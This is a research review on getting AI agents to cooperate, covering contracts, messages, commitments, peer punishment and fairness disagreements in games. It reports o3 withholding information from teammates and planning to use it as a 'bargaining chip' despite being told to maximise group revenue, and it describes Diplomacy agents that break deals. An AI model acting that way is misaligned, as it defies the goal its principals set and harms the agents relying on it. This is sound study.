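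Hughes and colleagues found that inequity aversion stopped helping when its penalties arrived late, and quick feedback may also account for much of the benefit of contracts. Researchers could test this by imposing the Harvest fine on selfish agents without letting them negotiate, or by adding the same fine to the controller's reward. If either did as well as MOCA, MOCA's success would be due to the researchers' knowledge of the game.

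A central controller is a poor stand-in for agents trained to value the group's payoff. Agents trained separately on the summed reward each have their own policy, so a designer can pair one with agents it didn't train with. The controller chooses every agent's actions, so nobody can test whether it would cooperate with an outsider or be exploited by one. Separately trained agents might also have been a stronger baseline for MOCA, since language models trained on the summed reward achieved nearly full welfare in Trust-and-Split.

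### One-word messages against written lessons

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, compared a message channel with a curriculum, a series of games that get harder. They tested messages mainly in a four-player Stag Hunt, which pays each player 10 if all four hunt stag. El Mir and colleagues later used the same game and the same four open language models.

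Over three rounds without messages, groups of four different models never cooperated. When each model could broadcast one word before each round, they usually settled on the word "stag", which was clearer than alternatives such as "together".

Madmoun and Lahlou reported 48.3 per cent cooperation with messages in their March 2026 abstract, but El Mir and colleagues cite the same result as 96.7 per cent. The higher figure is almost certainly right. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested groups made up of two pairs of related models. They first reported 50 per cent cooperation with messages for these groups, and an average payoff of exactly 30 with no variation. Players can each earn 30 points over three rounds only if all four hunt stag every time, so the true rate was 100 per cent.

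A later revision gives rates of 100 per cent for these groups and 96.7 per cent for the mixed ones, both double the earlier figures. The rate for the paired groups without messages stayed at 52.2 per cent. The original calculation probably counted each round with messages twice, once for the message and once for the move.

El Mir and colleagues' own games support the same conclusion. With the same four models and no liar, players hunted stag 89 per cent of the time, and all four did so in 77 per cent of rounds. The two studies share an author, but these were new games.

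Some of the effect may come from the prompts. When models could send a word, the prompt told them to choose one "that will help you coordinate with others". The prompt without messages lacked this hint and asked them to analyse "the risk of coordination failure". El Mir and colleagues found that wording alone could change cooperation in this game considerably.

The curriculum prepared the models for a different game, a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Each of four players got 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and the pot grew by 60 per cent before they split it. A player could then spend a token to take three from another player. Before playing this game, the models played a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a four-player one and a short public goods game without punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the records and wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, which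 the researchers added to every player's prompt in the next stage.

This procedure did not change the models' weights. It tested written advice, so its results provide little evidence about the reward-based training described earlier.

The researchers ran about 30 trials in each of the first four conditions below. Over ten rounds where nobody punished, each player would earn 320 if everyone contributed everything and 200 if nobody contributed. The last column uses these two figures.

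| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff | Normalised welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | 0.10 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 | −0.01 |
| All three games, scrambled order | 182.0 | −0.15 |
| All three games, in order | 153.6 | −0.39 |
| All three games, neutral lessons | 251.1 | 0.43 |

The full curriculum cut payoffs by 27.4 per cent, which Madmoun and Lahlou attribute to "learned pessimism". The early games lasted only three rounds, and the lessons drawn from them were to defect from the start. The models then applied those lessons to a longer game where cooperation had a better chance. About 62 per cent of the explanations the researchers examined fitted this description.

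Pessimism can't be the whole explanation, though. Players who never contribute or punish end up with 200 tokens each, and any contribution raises the average, so an average below 200 must come from punishment. Each token spent on punishment removes four from the group, the one spent and the three taken from the punished player. The players with the full curriculum must therefore have spent at least 11.6 tokens each on punishing one another.

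The written explanations suggest how this may have happened. In the version with only the short public goods game, a DeepSeek agent punished a player who contributed 10 tokens when others gave 12 to 15, and cited a lesson about the value of immediate punishment to justify it.

To test whether the earlier games or the lessons had lowered payoffs, the researchers repeated the full curriculum but replaced the lessons with bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully". Payoffs rose to 251.1, so the content of the original lessons was evidently harmful. Oddly, these players also beat those with no preparation, who averaged 211.7. The prompts included only the current game's history, so the generic advice was all that carried over from earlier games. Either that advice raised payoffs by 39 tokens or results vary a lot between batches of games. A separate batch with no lessons and no messages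 averaged 184.4 instead of 211.7, which suggests that the difference came from variation between batches.

That batch came from an experiment in which Madmoun and Lahlou added one-word messages to the public goods game, using both the original multiplier and a higher one.

| Multiplier | Messages | Share of tokens contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
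| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions but reduced payoffs by 31 per cent, slightly more than the full curriculum did. The researchers explain that models that announced cooperation became targets for free-riding and punishment. Neither method seems to have helped in this game, the only one where they tried both. Their abstract contrasts messages in a Stag Hunt, where players need only reassurance, with lessons in a social dilemma, where players must also resist the temptation to defect.

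With four players and a multiplier of 4.0, each contributed token returns one token to every player, including the contributor, so players lose nothing by contributing. The researchers repeated this version with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, and cooperation again rose from none without messages to full with them, but the models only had to agree to something that required no sacrifice.

The payoffs in this experiment are also inconsistent. If all four players contribute everything at a multiplier of 4.0, each earns 80 a round, or 800 over ten rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou report 480 and call it optimal, which would be correct for six rounds. The games without messages must have been longer, because players who contribute 55 per cent earn at most 53 a round and would need at least nine rounds to reach the reported 457.9.

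If the games with messages stopped after six rounds, messages raised the payoff from about 18 tokens a round to 21 at a multiplier of 1.6. The finding that messages made these groups poorer is therefore doubtful until someone checks the records.

### Plans that bind only if everyone agrees

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, had reinforcement-learning agents agree on actions without paying each other. Before every move, each agent proposes an action. All agents see the combined plan and decide whether to commit to it. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the plan. If anyone declines, all the agents choose their actions freely. The researchers call this a Markov Commitment Game.

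The arrangement works like the mediator described earlier, which cooperates only when both players delegate, except that the players write the plan themselves. Suppose that in the running Prisoner's Dilemma, Column proposes to defect while Row proposes to cooperate. Row would get nothing under this plan, so it declines, and Column gains nothing by its proposal. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection.

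Agents that learn by trial and error can easily miss the better outcome. An agent has no reason to propose cooperation until its partner has learned to commit, and the partner has no reason to learn this until it receives proposals worth accepting. Zhu and colleagues designed differentiable commitment learning (DCL) to address this. A DCL agent calculates how changing its proposals would change the others' chance of committing, and how that would affect its own reward. This resembles opponent shaping, but a LOLA agent accounts for how its partner will learn, whereas a DCL agent accounts for how its partner will respond to the current proposal. In the basic version, agents can see each other's policies, while in a decentralised version they estimate them.

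Another version adds a penalty to the training of proposals:

λ × (sum over all agents *j* of min{0, Q_j(plan) − Q_j(no plan)})

Q_j is the total reward that agent *j* can expect, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose Row proposes to defect while Column cooperates. Column expects 0 from this plan and 1 without it, so the penalty is −λ, which pushes Row towards proposals that Column would accept. Zhu and colleagues argue that the agents remain self-interested because they can still turn down any plan. But the penalty makes Row's proposals depend on Column's payoff as well as its own, so this version includes a little of the first approach.

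The researchers compared DCL with four other methods, averaging each over ten runs.

| Method | What the training maximises | Result in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| DCL | Each player's own reward | Mutual cooperation |
| Independent learning | Each player's own reward | Mutual defection |
| MOCA | Each player's own reward, including contract payments | Mutual defection |
| Mediator | Players' own rewards; the mediator learns from the total | Second best |
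| Mediator that players must gain by following | The same, within that limit | Settled on neither |

Only the mediators learned from the group's total payoff. Apart from the penalty in one version of DCL, the players weren't trained to value each other's payoffs or to reciprocate. The experiment therefore compares several mechanisms and several ways of teaching selfish agents to use them, but can't show whether commitment works better than cooperative training.

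MOCA did no better than plain selfish learning in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, although Christoffersen and colleagues had reported that contracts reach the best possible total in the same game. Zhu and colleagues used the published code and attribute the difference to the contracts on offer. In the original experiments, the researchers had already decided that the contract would be a fine for defecting, so the agents only had to settle the amount. Without a hand-picked family of contracts, the agents did not find one that all of them would accept.

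DCL also did best in a game where two players start at opposite ends of a line of squares. At every step, a player earns 1 for each square it has advanced and loses 2 for each square the other has advanced. Together, the players do best by staying on their starting squares, which earns them zero, but each gains by advancing whatever the other does. DCL was the only method whose agents learned to stay on their starting squares.

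Another game is harder for an agreement about actions.

| | Column plays A1 | Column plays A2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A1** | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **Row plays A2** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In any single round, one player has to accept −1 for the other to get 2, so no plan for one round benefits both. But if they take turns, each earns 1 every two rounds, or 8 over the 16 rounds. Zhu and colleagues let DCL agents commit to several moves at once, and the agents learned to alternate. The researchers describe this extension only for their own method, so the other methods may have failed here because they lacked it. A contract could in principle have solved the problem in one round by having the player who gets 2 pay the other 1.5.

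The researchers then tried DCL with the penalty in public goods games of 2, 3, 5 and 10 players, where the pot grows by half. The agents unanimously approved more than 99 per cent of plans, and most agents proposed to contribute. But unanimity doesn't rule out free-riding. If seven of ten players put in one unit each, everyone gets back 1.05. The seven contributors gain 0.05 each, so they have a reason to commit, while the other three gain 1.05 each without contributing.

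Zhu and colleagues also argue, based on the policies the agents learned, that DCL agents are robust against malicious partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents reject plans in which they would cooperate while the partner defects, and they defect when no plan takes effect. They accept plans in which they defect and the partner cooperates, so they would exploit a partner that had learned to cooperate unconditionally. Unlike Piche and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues didn't train new opponents against their agents.

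### What a fair test needs

An experiment needs four versions of the same game to separate the effects of the two approaches: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. The three studies cover these versions unevenly.

| Study | Neither | Cooperative training alone | Mechanism alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoffersen and colleagues | Selfish agents | Central controller | Contracts, gifts | None |
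| Madmoun and Lahlou | No lessons or messages | Written lessons only | One-word messages | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Selfish agents | None | Plans, contracts, mediators | Plans with the penalty, in part |

The combined version is easy to leave out if one assumes that two helpful things will simply add up. The running Prisoner's Dilemma shows why they may not. Suppose training gives each agent a weight *w* on its partner's payoff, and a contract makes a defector pay its partner a fine *f*. Cooperating then changes an agent's own payoff by *f* − 1 and its partner's by 2 − *f*, so the agent cooperates if

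f − 1 + w(2 − f) > 0

Neither training with a weight of 0.25 nor a fine of 0.8 is enough to produce cooperation on its own. Together they give −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, so the agents cooperate. Researchers who tested each alone would measure a normalised welfare of 0 both times and conclude that neither works.

The two approaches can also interfere with each other, because training one player to be generous can remove a selfish partner's reason to sign a contract. Selfish players sign because they expect mutual defection without a contract. But a selfish player whose partner always cooperates earns 3 by refusing to sign and then defecting, compared with 2 by signing.

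All four versions have to use the same game, and it has to be possible for the agents to fail at it. Messages make cooperation easy in a Stag Hunt, and if either method alone already produces full cooperation, combining them can't do better. Imperfect enforcement and fines that are slightly too small would make differences easier to see.

The cooperative training should act on individual agents, by changing their rewards or teaching them to reciprocate, so that researchers can pair them with other agents afterwards. Both groups of agents also need the same information about the game. If designers write a contract that penalizes taking apples from sparse patches, they should either give the trained agents a signal when this happens or let the agents under the contract learn for themselves what to penalize.

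The training budget should include all the practice a mechanism requires, such as the nine-tenths of training that MOCA spends on random contracts, and each method should get the same amount of tuning. Even then, one method may lose only because its training got stuck. To check this, researchers could start the losing method from the behaviour that the winner found. If a central controller started from MOCA's policy in Cleanup and kept it, they would know that the controller's goal was sound and that its training had failed to find the policy.

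The researchers should then test the agents from all four versions with the same set of partners, including copies, separately trained agents, selfish agents and opponents trained with equal effort to exploit each version. Some partners should be free to refuse the contract, so that a mechanism's score doesn't depend on everybody signing. The researchers would also have to let all the agents keep learning from their own original rewards, with any mechanism still in place, because a trained disposition may fade and an agent may find a loophole in a contract.

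Noisier games require more runs. In Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game, two batches run under the same conditions differed by 27 tokens, nearly half the apparent effect of the full curriculum.

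## Trained agents with communication and enforcement together

None of the three comparisons above fully combined cooperative training with a mechanism, so they can't show whether one approach makes the other unnecessary or helps it work. The earliest relevant evidence comes from experiments with people, who bring their own dispositions to any mechanism. Many will keep a promise or punish a cheat even when it costs them money.

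### Discussion and fines in a shared-resource game

Fisheries and forests are common-pool resources, meaning it is hard to keep people out and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people who share such a resource can keep their agreements without an outside authority to enforce them. In some groups members could talk, in some they could fine each other, and in some they could do both.

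In each round, participants divided their tokens between a safe option, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared resource, which paid less per token as the group invested more. Suppose eight people share a resource that pays 23 cents a token, minus a quarter of a cent for every token the group has invested. The group does best by investing 36 tokens in total. Each token then returns 14 cents, and the group gains 324 cents over the safe option. But an extra token lowers the return on everyone's tokens, and the person who invests it bears only part of that loss. Selfish players would therefore invest 8 tokens each, which is also what theory predicted for the actual experiments. The return then drops to 7 cents a token and the group's gain to 128 cents, about 40 per cent of the maximum. If the group invests more than 72 tokens, it earns less than it would have from the safe option alone.

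The figures below show the share of the maximum gain that groups achieved. They come from *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998), which summarises this line of experiments.

| Condition | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion or fines | 37% | −3% |
| Discussion before every round | Nearly 100% | 62% |
| Fines only | Not tested | 39%, before the cost of fining |
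| One discussion, then fines | Not tested | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining |
| Group wrote its own rules and fines | Not tested | 93% |
| Group declined to write rules | Not tested | 56% |

Groups talked face to face, then returned to their terminals to decide in private. They saw only the group's total investment, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. Even so, participants broke their agreements only 5 per cent of the time with 10 tokens and 13 per cent with 25. When someone did cheat, the others complained angrily at the next discussion, which often got the cheater to comply again.

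In the experiments with fines, a participant could pay between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from somebody else. People did pay, although a selfish player never would, as in the earlier example of a fine after the Prisoner's Dilemma. They mostly fined those who had invested too much, but a few who had been fined took revenge on participants they suspected of fining them. When participants could not discuss what to do, the fees and fines wiped out the gains from better behaviour.

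Fines were much more useful once a group had talked. After costs, one discussion followed by fines achieved 69 per cent of the maximum gain, compared with 62 per cent for discussion alone. The difference may understate the effect of fines, because the groups without them talked before every round. The groups that wrote their own rules did best and broke them only 4 per cent of the time, while the groups that chose not to write rules defected 42 per cent of the time. But only six groups took part, and the four that chose to adopt rules might have cooperated well without them, because they were able to agree.

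Later experiments make the case for fines look weaker. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) found that peer punishment did not increase cooperation, whether or not people could also talk, while talk alone was significantly more effective. The order in which people talk and fine each other may also matter. *Covenants before the swords* (2020) studied groups whose members differed from one another, and found that people used fines far less if they had talked first. Those who started with fines were less likely to reach an agreement afterwards.

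Among people, then, most of the improvement in cooperation seems to come from discussion. Peer fines also depend on disposition, since somebody has to be willing to pay to impose them. A designer who gives AI agents the power to fine each other must therefore train them to use it, or have somebody outside the group enforce the rules.

### A learning algorithm that talks

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) combined learning with messages several years before language models could play these games. They started with S++, an existing algorithm that seeks its own payoff but adapts to its partner during a repeated game.

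S++ first uses the game's payoffs to work out a set of strategies, which the researchers call experts. Some propose a way for the players to share the gains and punish a partner that deviates, some propose the same without punishment, and one guarantees the best payoff available against a hostile partner. The agent also has an aspiration level, the average payoff it thinks it can achieve. It discards any expert that couldn't reach that level, follows one of those that remain for *m* rounds, and then updates its aspiration:

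new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff over those rounds

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the aspiration changes. Suppose an agent in the running Prisoner's Dilemma starts with an aspiration of 2.5, and λᵐ is 0.9. Only strategies that exploit its partner could earn that much. If the partner responds by defecting and the agent averages 1, its aspiration falls to 2.35, and after four such stretches it is just under 2. Experts that propose mutual cooperation now qualify. Once both players cooperate, each earns 2 and is satisfied, so neither has much reason to try something else.

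Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across 144 types of two-player game, lasting from 100 to 50,000 rounds. The algorithm S++ came first or second on all six measures at every game length. Versions of tit-for-tat did well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but not consistently in other games. When S++ played with people, they reached mutual cooperation in under 30 per cent of rounds, but people did not consistently cooperate with each other either.

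The researchers then built S#, which is S++ with a fixed list of phrases. Before each round, it can announce the current expert's plan, threaten its partner or explain its behaviour. It also favours experts that fit its partner's latest proposal, as long as they meet its aspiration. In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games, one of them a Prisoner's Dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#.

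Messages doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two S# players cooperated about as often without messages as those pairs did with them, and even more often with messages. So learning partly replaced communication when both players used the same algorithm, but cooperation between a person and a machine needed both.

Crandall and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between people and machines to two human habits. People sometimes abandoned a cooperative pattern that was working, which nearly always cost them money, and many broke promises. S# mostly kept its word because it generated its messages from the strategy it was about to follow. The researchers estimate that two people could have done nearly as well as two machines if they had been as loyal and honest as the machines, assuming nothing else about their play changed.

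This link between what an agent says and what it plans matters more than having a way to communicate. In Trust-and-Split, selfishly trained models told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins. The language models that Shi and colleagues tested often broke the promises assigned to them. Language models can say far more than S# could, but nothing in an ordinary model forces its next move to match its last message.

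The newer paper *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemmas with communication. People cooperated less with language models given selfish or cooperative personas than with human partners. They cooperated about as much with models given a fair persona as with humans, even though these models occasionally broke their promises. Training an agent to be as kind as possible may therefore not get the most cooperation from people.

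### Agents that punish broken agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each try to take a majority of the provinces marked as supply centres on a map of Europe. An army can support another player's army, so players gain by planning moves together. But everyone moves at the same time, and the rules do not enforce promises.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, took agents that had learned to play without communicating and gave them a way to make deals in pairs. One version let them agree not to attack each other on the next turn. The other let them agree on the exact moves both would make. To choose those moves, agents simulated the next turn under many possible deals and looked for one with a high value of

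(own gain from the deal) × (partner's gain from the deal)

where each gain is the improvement in a player's expected result compared with having no deal. A deal that helps only one side scores zero, so the formula favours deals that both have reason to accept.

When the game enforced the deals, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate. The researchers then removed the enforcement and introduced agents that broke deals. The more sophisticated kind assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and chose its own best move in response. It won two to three times as often as honest negotiators, so agents that broke deals could take most of the benefit of negotiation.

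Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents refused to deal with a cheat for the rest of the game, which reduced the cheat's advantage and sometimes reversed it. Others actively punished the cheat by choosing moves to maximise

V_i − α × V_j

where V_i is the punisher's estimated chance of winning, V_j is the cheat's, and α is 1. Suppose one move leaves both with a 20 per cent chance, while another leaves the punisher with 18 per cent and the cheat with 10. The punisher picks the second move and gives up 2 points to take 10 from the cheat. This is the weighted reward from earlier in the report with a weight of −1, switched on only after a player breaks an agreement. Where punishers were in the majority, agents that broke deals whenever it looked profitable won much less often than the punishers did.

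The researchers also built a cleverer cheat, which kept its agreements until the immediate gain from breaking them was large enough and its opponents were too weak to do much about it. They tuned both thresholds for games against six punishers. The best version kept 99.8 per cent of its agreements not to attack and 99.7 per cent of its agreements on exact moves. When it broke an agreement not to attack, it did so on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns.

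Even this cheat won only 1.7 per cent more often than the punishers under non-aggression agreements, and 1.0 per cent more often under agreements on exact moves. If every game has one winner, the larger figure means the cheat won about 14.5 per cent of games, compared with 14.25 per cent for each punisher. Training agents to punish cheating had almost removed the need for outside enforcement.

However, the cheat still had a slight advantage, so selfish agents that kept learning would have a reason to copy it. Punishing also leaves the punisher worse off, especially when many players break deals, so agents might learn to leave punishing to others. Kramár and colleagues examined these incentives and concluded that a population of punishers is only close to an equilibrium. They suggest that playing repeatedly with the same opponents, or adding reputations or something like a court, might make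 it more stable.

The cheat was also a fairly limited opponent, because the researchers tuned only two thresholds and kept its underlying play fixed. Training a new policy to exploit the punishers, as Piche and colleagues did against their own agents, would be a harder test. Since only one player can win at Diplomacy, win rates show who benefited from honest dealing but not whether the group did better.

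### Models that withhold free help

In the studies so far, agents that failed to cooperate usually had an incentive not to. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed that incentive to see whether agents would still fail to cooperate. Ten copies of a language model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept its own copy. Each task paid $10,000 to the agent that submitted it, but every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

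A selfish agent would be indifferent about sending, and an agent that gave any weight to the others' payoffs would always send, so this isn't a social dilemma. If everyone asks for what they need and answers requests promptly, each task takes two rounds. Ten agents with two tasks at a time can then finish about 200 tasks, and a script that followed this policy finished 204.

To find out why models fell short, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system sent all the requests, so the models mainly had to decide whether to share. In another, it answered every request truthfully, so the models only had to ask and submit. The researchers also tried three changes that automated neither side: giving the models a written protocol that told them to request, send and submit promptly, paying them a $1,000 bonus for each piece shared, and hiding other agents'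 earnings. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the script's total. The last three columns are calculated from the reported changes.

| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Sharing automated | Protocol | Bonus | Earnings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
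| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash show the clearest contrast. When sharing was automated, o3 did nearly everything right, so it evidently could do the task, and its problem was sending information to others. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but did badly at asking and submitting, which is a failure of competence. A designer who saw only their low baseline scores might have given both the same remedy.

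The models' written reasoning supports this reading of o3. About 39 per cent of o3's private notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it had no need to bargain. It is hard to tell whether o3 was disposed to compete or misunderstood the game, because a model that mistakenly treats information as something it must trade for could withhold it even with no disposition to compete.

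Other results fit the researchers' categories less well. Without automation, o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests and reached half the maximum, but it reached only 17 per cent of the maximum when an automated system sent the requests. A fixed unwillingness to share can't explain that drop. The system asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have handled so many messages badly. Yadav and colleagues also class GPT-5-mini as unwilling to share rather than unable to do the task, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did, possibly because the protocol told models to answer requests and so addressed unwillingness as well as inability.

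The bonus worked best for o3, nearly tripling its output. This subsidy came from outside the game, which *CoopEval*'s rules would forbid, but agents could have funded it themselves. An agent that paid $1,000 for each of the four pieces needed for a $10,000 task would still keep $6,000. Hiding earnings had mixed effects, including a 15 per cent drop in Claude Sonnet 4's output. That condition also deleted public messages and the agents' own earlier notes, so the drop may have had little to do with competition.

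The correlation between general ability and performance was close to zero, so the results don't show that more capable models cooperate less, despite the paper's title. With eight models, the researchers could have detected only a very strong correlation. All eight models date from 2025, and each worked only with copies of itself.

Automating the sharing was also a form of commitment, because the models could no longer withhold anything. It helped o3 far more than the bonus or the protocol did, but it did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already willing to share.

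## Unfamiliar partners, unequal terms and coercion

Most agents in the experiments above played with copies of themselves or with partners built by the same researchers. In real use, an agent will often meet agents from other developers, who may use different training methods and have different ideas of a fair deal. Mechanisms don't remove this problem, because agents still have to agree on what their contract or mediator should do.

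### Contests with unfamiliar partners

Entrants in two public contests had to build agents that could cooperate with strangers. In the first, held in 2023, teams built agents for four games from Melting Pot, a collection of grid worlds that includes Cleanup. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024, *Melting Pot Contest*) tested each team's agents in 51 new scenarios, alongside bots the team had never seen. The team's agents were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

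The organisers scored each team by the average reward of its own agents, on a scale where 1 matched the best earlier method. Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1, but this is little evidence of cooperation because the score left out the bots' rewards. The bots often did badly alongside high-ranking teams. Instead of using learning, the winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game, including a way to tell its own agents from the bots.

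Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results in *Beyond the high score*. They estimated how well each entry did when a scenario called for particular social abilities, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and when it called for none. High-scoring entries stood out mainly when no such ability was needed, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. These estimates are rough because only a few scenarios tested some of the abilities.

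One of the stronger entries used a form of group-reward training, in which the team trained its agents on the sum of their rewards. In the two games about harvesting and cleaning, the agents picked up bad habits when they trained without competitors, so the team added outside players. Weis and colleagues' small networks also learned to cooperate only when they trained with a mixture of partners.

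The second contest, Concordia, took place at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024 and used language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams, which all had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The teams wrote the code around the model, such as the agent's memory and the questions the agent answered before acting. The agents haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, arranged to meet friends at a pub, and played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma on a reality show. They could talk to each other in plain English, and another language model decided the results of their actions.

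The average score was 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest, so it can't be compared with normalised welfare, where 0 means universal defection. Only five entries clearly beat the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in how well they persuaded others.

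The leading entries then played each other, and the agent that came fourth in the main ranking won. So an agent that does well with the organisers' partners is not necessarily the best partner for other strong agents.

Smith and colleagues warn that the low scores may not show the limits of language models. Several teams reported much better results in the practice scenarios than in the 14 new ones, so they may have tailored their agents too closely to the practice set. The model also sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, and current models are far more capable. Neither contest compared mechanisms, so these results mostly concern how teams built their agents.

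### Cooperative agents with different ideas of fairness

Some failures with strangers have nothing to do with selfishness or lack of skill. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied games with several cooperative outcomes that the players rank differently. In one, two players want to go to a concert together:

| | Column picks Bach | Column picks Stravinsky |
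|---|---|---|
| **Row picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player can gain by going to a different concert from the other, so this isn't a social dilemma. But the players can reasonably disagree about which concert to choose. Bach gives the higher total, 5 compared with 4, while Stravinsky is better for the player who gets less. If they toss a coin each time, they average 3 and 1.5. This gives the highest product of the two payoffs, a standard that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for one concert and 2 and 3 for the other, every impartial standard would favour the coin toss.

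The researchers trained agents on a repeated version of this game using either LOLA, the opponent-shaping method described earlier, or a form of tit-for-tat for learning agents. The tit-for-tat method trains one policy to maximise whatever measure of group welfare the developer chooses, and another to punish a partner that defects. Some of the tit-for-tat agents maximised the total payoff, and others maximised a version that penalised inequality, based on Hughes and colleagues' formula.

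An earlier draft from March 2021 gives the payoffs. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues report these averages per round:

| Pairing | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both maximising the total, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both averse to inequality, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
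| Tit-for-tat, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the repeated game Bach or Stravinsky, LOLA agents that had trained together usually settled on Bach every time, Stravinsky every time or alternating. Different training runs settled on different arrangements, so agents from separate runs often clashed, and their total payoff fell by half. Two developers could therefore use the same method and still produce agents that can't work together. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, separately trained agents cooperated without difficulty.

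The tit-for-tat agents did well with separately trained partners if their developers had chosen the same measure of welfare. If the measures differed, one agent always chose Bach and the other always chose Stravinsky, and neither responded to the mismatch. In a more complicated grid game, the agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to even out the rewards for defection and punished it. Training an agent to retaliate can therefore make disagreements about fairness worse.

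As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave agents several welfare measures instead of one. When an agent noticed its partner following a different measure, it chose again from its own list, and it punished only what it still recognised as defection. This worked whenever the two agents' lists had a measure in common. But a flexible agent ends up accepting a stubborn partner's terms. The experiments also assumed that the agents knew each other's payoffs, but competing companies may have reason to misreport theirs.

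### Talking and bargaining over the terms

In the draft, Stastny and colleagues also let agents talk before they played. Each agent announced which welfare measures it would accept. If the lists overlapped, the agents used a measure drawn at random from the overlap. If not, each acted on its own favourite. This turns the choice of concert into a new game:

| | Column accepts only the equal outcome | Column accepts either |
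|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts only the highest total** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

(The draft's text gives the payoffs when both refuse to compromise as 1.0 and 0.3, which conflicts with the zeros in its own table.)

Talk helps if at least one agent is willing to compromise. But if both are flexible, Row can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by becoming stubborn, and Column can raise its own from 1.5 to 2 in the same way. If both become stubborn, they get nothing. Their disagreement about which concert to attend has become a disagreement about who should give way. They might also disagree about the odds in the random draw, since Row would like them to favour Bach.

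A contract can do more, because payments let the players choose the outcome with the highest total and then share it however they like. If both go to Bach and Row pays Column 1.5, each ends up with 2.5, so they no longer have to choose between a larger total and an equal split. But they still have to agree on the payment, and if they can't, they may end up at different concerts. Formal contracting avoids this dispute by letting only one agent make proposals. If both players expect to get nothing without a contract, whichever one makes the proposals can get nearly all of the 5.

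### Who keeps the gain from a contract

The proposer has the same advantage in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example. In the equilibrium that Christoffersen and colleagues describe, the proposer gets 3 and its partner gets 1, no more than the partner would have gotten by refusing. Normalised welfare is 1 even though one player receives none of the benefit.

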